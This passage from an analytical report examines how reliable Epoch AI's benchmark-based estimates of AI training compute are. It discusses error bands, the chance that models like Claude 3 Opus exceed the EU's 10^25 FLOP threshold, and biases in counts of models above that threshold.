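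The held-out test gives some indirect evidence about the Likely band. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes seven whose compute was inferred only from benchmark scores, all labeled "Low-precision". If that label means a factor of ten, the held-out estimates all fell within the band. But this would happen 48% of the time if the band's true coverage were 90%, and still 8% of the time if it were only 70%.

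The factor-of-ten band leaves some room for closed models to be harder to estimate. With σ = 0.99, about 90% of estimates would be within a factor of 5 of the true value, so the band is wider than the held-out test requires. It would still contain 90% of true values if the typical error factor rose from 2.2 to about 3.1.

Old copies of the database could provide a better test, but Epoch AI began defining its labels as 90% intervals only in June 2024, so misses among earlier labels would not necessarily show that the current definition is wrong. The old copies might yield about 13 cases. Even 13 hits would establish only that coverage was at least 79%. Misses would be more informative, since four or more would occur only about 3% of the time if the intervals did have 90% coverage.

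Epoch AI has also published intervals for individual models. It estimated the compute cost of Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, at $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. That interval is nearly as narrow as a Confident band, even though MiniMax had not disclosed enough for a precise estimate. If MiniMax published the actual cost, that would test this interval but provide little evidence about the others.

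### Does accuracy on open models carry over to closed ones?

All six models in the held-out test have open weights. Their developers were unusually willing to publish details, which is why Epoch AI knew their training compute well enough to test its method.

The August 2026 audit *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* had compute figures for all 35 open-weight models in its sample but only eight of the 27 closed ones, and for no closed model released in 2026. The audit took most of its values from Epoch AI and Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's figures, and used release reports where appropriate. Some of the eight figures for closed models may therefore be outside estimates, so these models can't simply be added as test cases.

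The sample was not random, and the audit lists four relevant models that it left out, so 19 of 27 cannot be used to estimate the share of closed models that lack a compute figure. The missing values still matter because they depend on what developers choose to disclose. If developers also train closed models differently, the hit rate for open models might not hold for closed ones, however many open models are tested.

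Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found compute values for 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023, so gaps in the data are not entirely new. It also notes that developers of the largest models have tended to publish fewer training details in recent years. If that continues, estimates for new closed models will increasingly have to use open models or older ones as references.

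There are some good reasons to expect estimates for closed models to be about as accurate as those for open models. Closed developers use many of the same chips, and the arithmetic of training is the same whether or not the weights are public. When outsiders know the chip-hours and the number format, a wrong guess about utilization should cause similar errors for open and closed models. Famous closed models also attract more scrutiny. Analysts can combine benchmark scores with satellite images, executives' remarks and data center sizes, which may help them catch errors they would miss using benchmarks alone.

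The held-out test offers a little support, because the average error was no larger when Epoch AI withheld the whole Llama 3 family, leaving no closely related models in the fit.

There is more reason to doubt estimates that rely only on benchmark scores. These estimates may be too high for closed developers, who may get higher scores from the same compute by using data or methods that outsiders haven't seen. They can also be too low, as they probably were for GPT-4.5.

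Nikolić's method for estimating parameter counts was much less accurate on mixture-of-experts models than on dense ones, so an analyst who knew only the dense results would have been far too confident. Nikolić claimed only lower bounds for 21 closed models because he couldn't tell which were dense.

The held-out hit rates therefore seem optimistic for closed models when the estimate comes from benchmarks alone. If the typical error factor were 3 instead of 2.2, the share within a factor of two would fall from 52% to 39%. The factor of 3 is only an illustration, since no one has measured the error on closed models.

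### An estimate near the legal threshold

Epoch AI estimates 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for both Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, based on their benchmark scores. This is 1.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the models seem to be clearly above it. With the fitted error, the chance that the truth exceeds the threshold is:

Φ(ln 1.6 / 0.99) = Φ(0.48) ≈ 68%

Such a model therefore has nearly a one-in-three chance of actually being below the threshold. Using the geometric mean of the seven errors raises the probability that it is above the threshold to 71%, while assuming a typical error factor of 3 lowers it to 63%.

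Two other assumptions affect the probability more. If the upward bias in the held-out test is real, correcting for it by dividing the estimate by 1.4 gives about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and lowers the probability to roughly 55%.

The 68% probability also doesn't account for how common models of each size are. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists 19 models above 10^24 FLOP and only 4 above 10^25 at the end of 2023, based on Epoch AI's data. The number of models fell by a factor of nearly five for each tenfold increase in compute. Because smaller models are more common, an estimate slightly above the threshold is more likely to be an overestimate of a smaller model's compute. Accounting for this lowers the probability to about 42%.

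That last figure would be fair for a model about which nothing else was known. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were flagship models from companies with a lot of hardware, so they were more likely than an average model to be large. Epoch AI also describes Claude 3 Opus as similar to GPT-4 in training compute, which would put it above the threshold if the usual figure for GPT-4 is right. A probability somewhat above one half seems fair for both models, but the exact number depends heavily on prior assumptions.

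Under the simple calculation that gave 68%, a benchmark-based estimate would have to reach 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP before there was a 90% chance that the model was above the 10^25 threshold. A model with an estimate of 7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, would still have a 36% chance of being above it.

### Counting models above the threshold

Published counts generally treat a model as above the threshold if its best estimate is above it. Epoch AI left 22 uncertain models off its list of 33, some of them because their confidence intervals overlap the threshold, but so do the bands of many models that made the list. If "Low-precision" means a factor of ten, the band of every one of the 14 models with that label includes values below 10^25. (For some of them, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI has other evidence that supports a narrower range.)

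Several models are too close to the threshold for even a good estimate to show whether they exceed it. Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, six are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU allows developers a 30% margin in their own calculations, and a margin that size around any of these six estimates would extend below the threshold.

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will pass various thresholds by projecting the total compute available for training and dividing it among models of different sizes. Their method gave a median of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, with a 90% interval of 18 to 27, and Epoch AI had found 24. The agreement suggests that the method works reasonably well, but it doesn't show that either count is correct, because both rely on Epoch AI's estimates for individual models.

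Kumar and Manning set the largest model of 2024 at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to match Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, so an error in that estimate could also affect theirs. Epoch AI had inferred its figure from benchmark scores. With a typical error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction, the true value would be 1.7 × 10^25 or 8.4 × 10^25. Kumar and Manning's intervals reflect uncertainty about the growth of computing power, the share that goes to the largest model and how the rest is divided, but not this error.

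The 80% intervals in Epoch AI's own projection similarly cover the price and speed of hardware, the length of training runs and the distribution of compute across models. In its median scenario, about 30 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 is 24, with an interval of 12 to 38. The two forecasts are fairly close, but they use the same historical data.

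Random errors in individual estimates tend to inflate the count of models above a threshold, because more models lie just below it than just above it, so more are wrongly moved up than down. If every model's compute were estimated from benchmark scores with the fitted error, and the number of models fell with size as it did in 2023, the count above 10^25 would be about 25% too high. The effect on Epoch AI's list is probably smaller, since many of its estimates use better information. Omitting models that nobody has estimated would lower the count.

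A count could include this uncertainty by adding up each model's probability of being above the threshold. For the seven models on Epoch AI's list whose estimates rely only on benchmarks, the simple calculation gives a total of 5.8, so about one of them is probably below the threshold. If each of the 22 models left off the list had a 20% chance of being above the threshold, they would add more than four models to the expected count.
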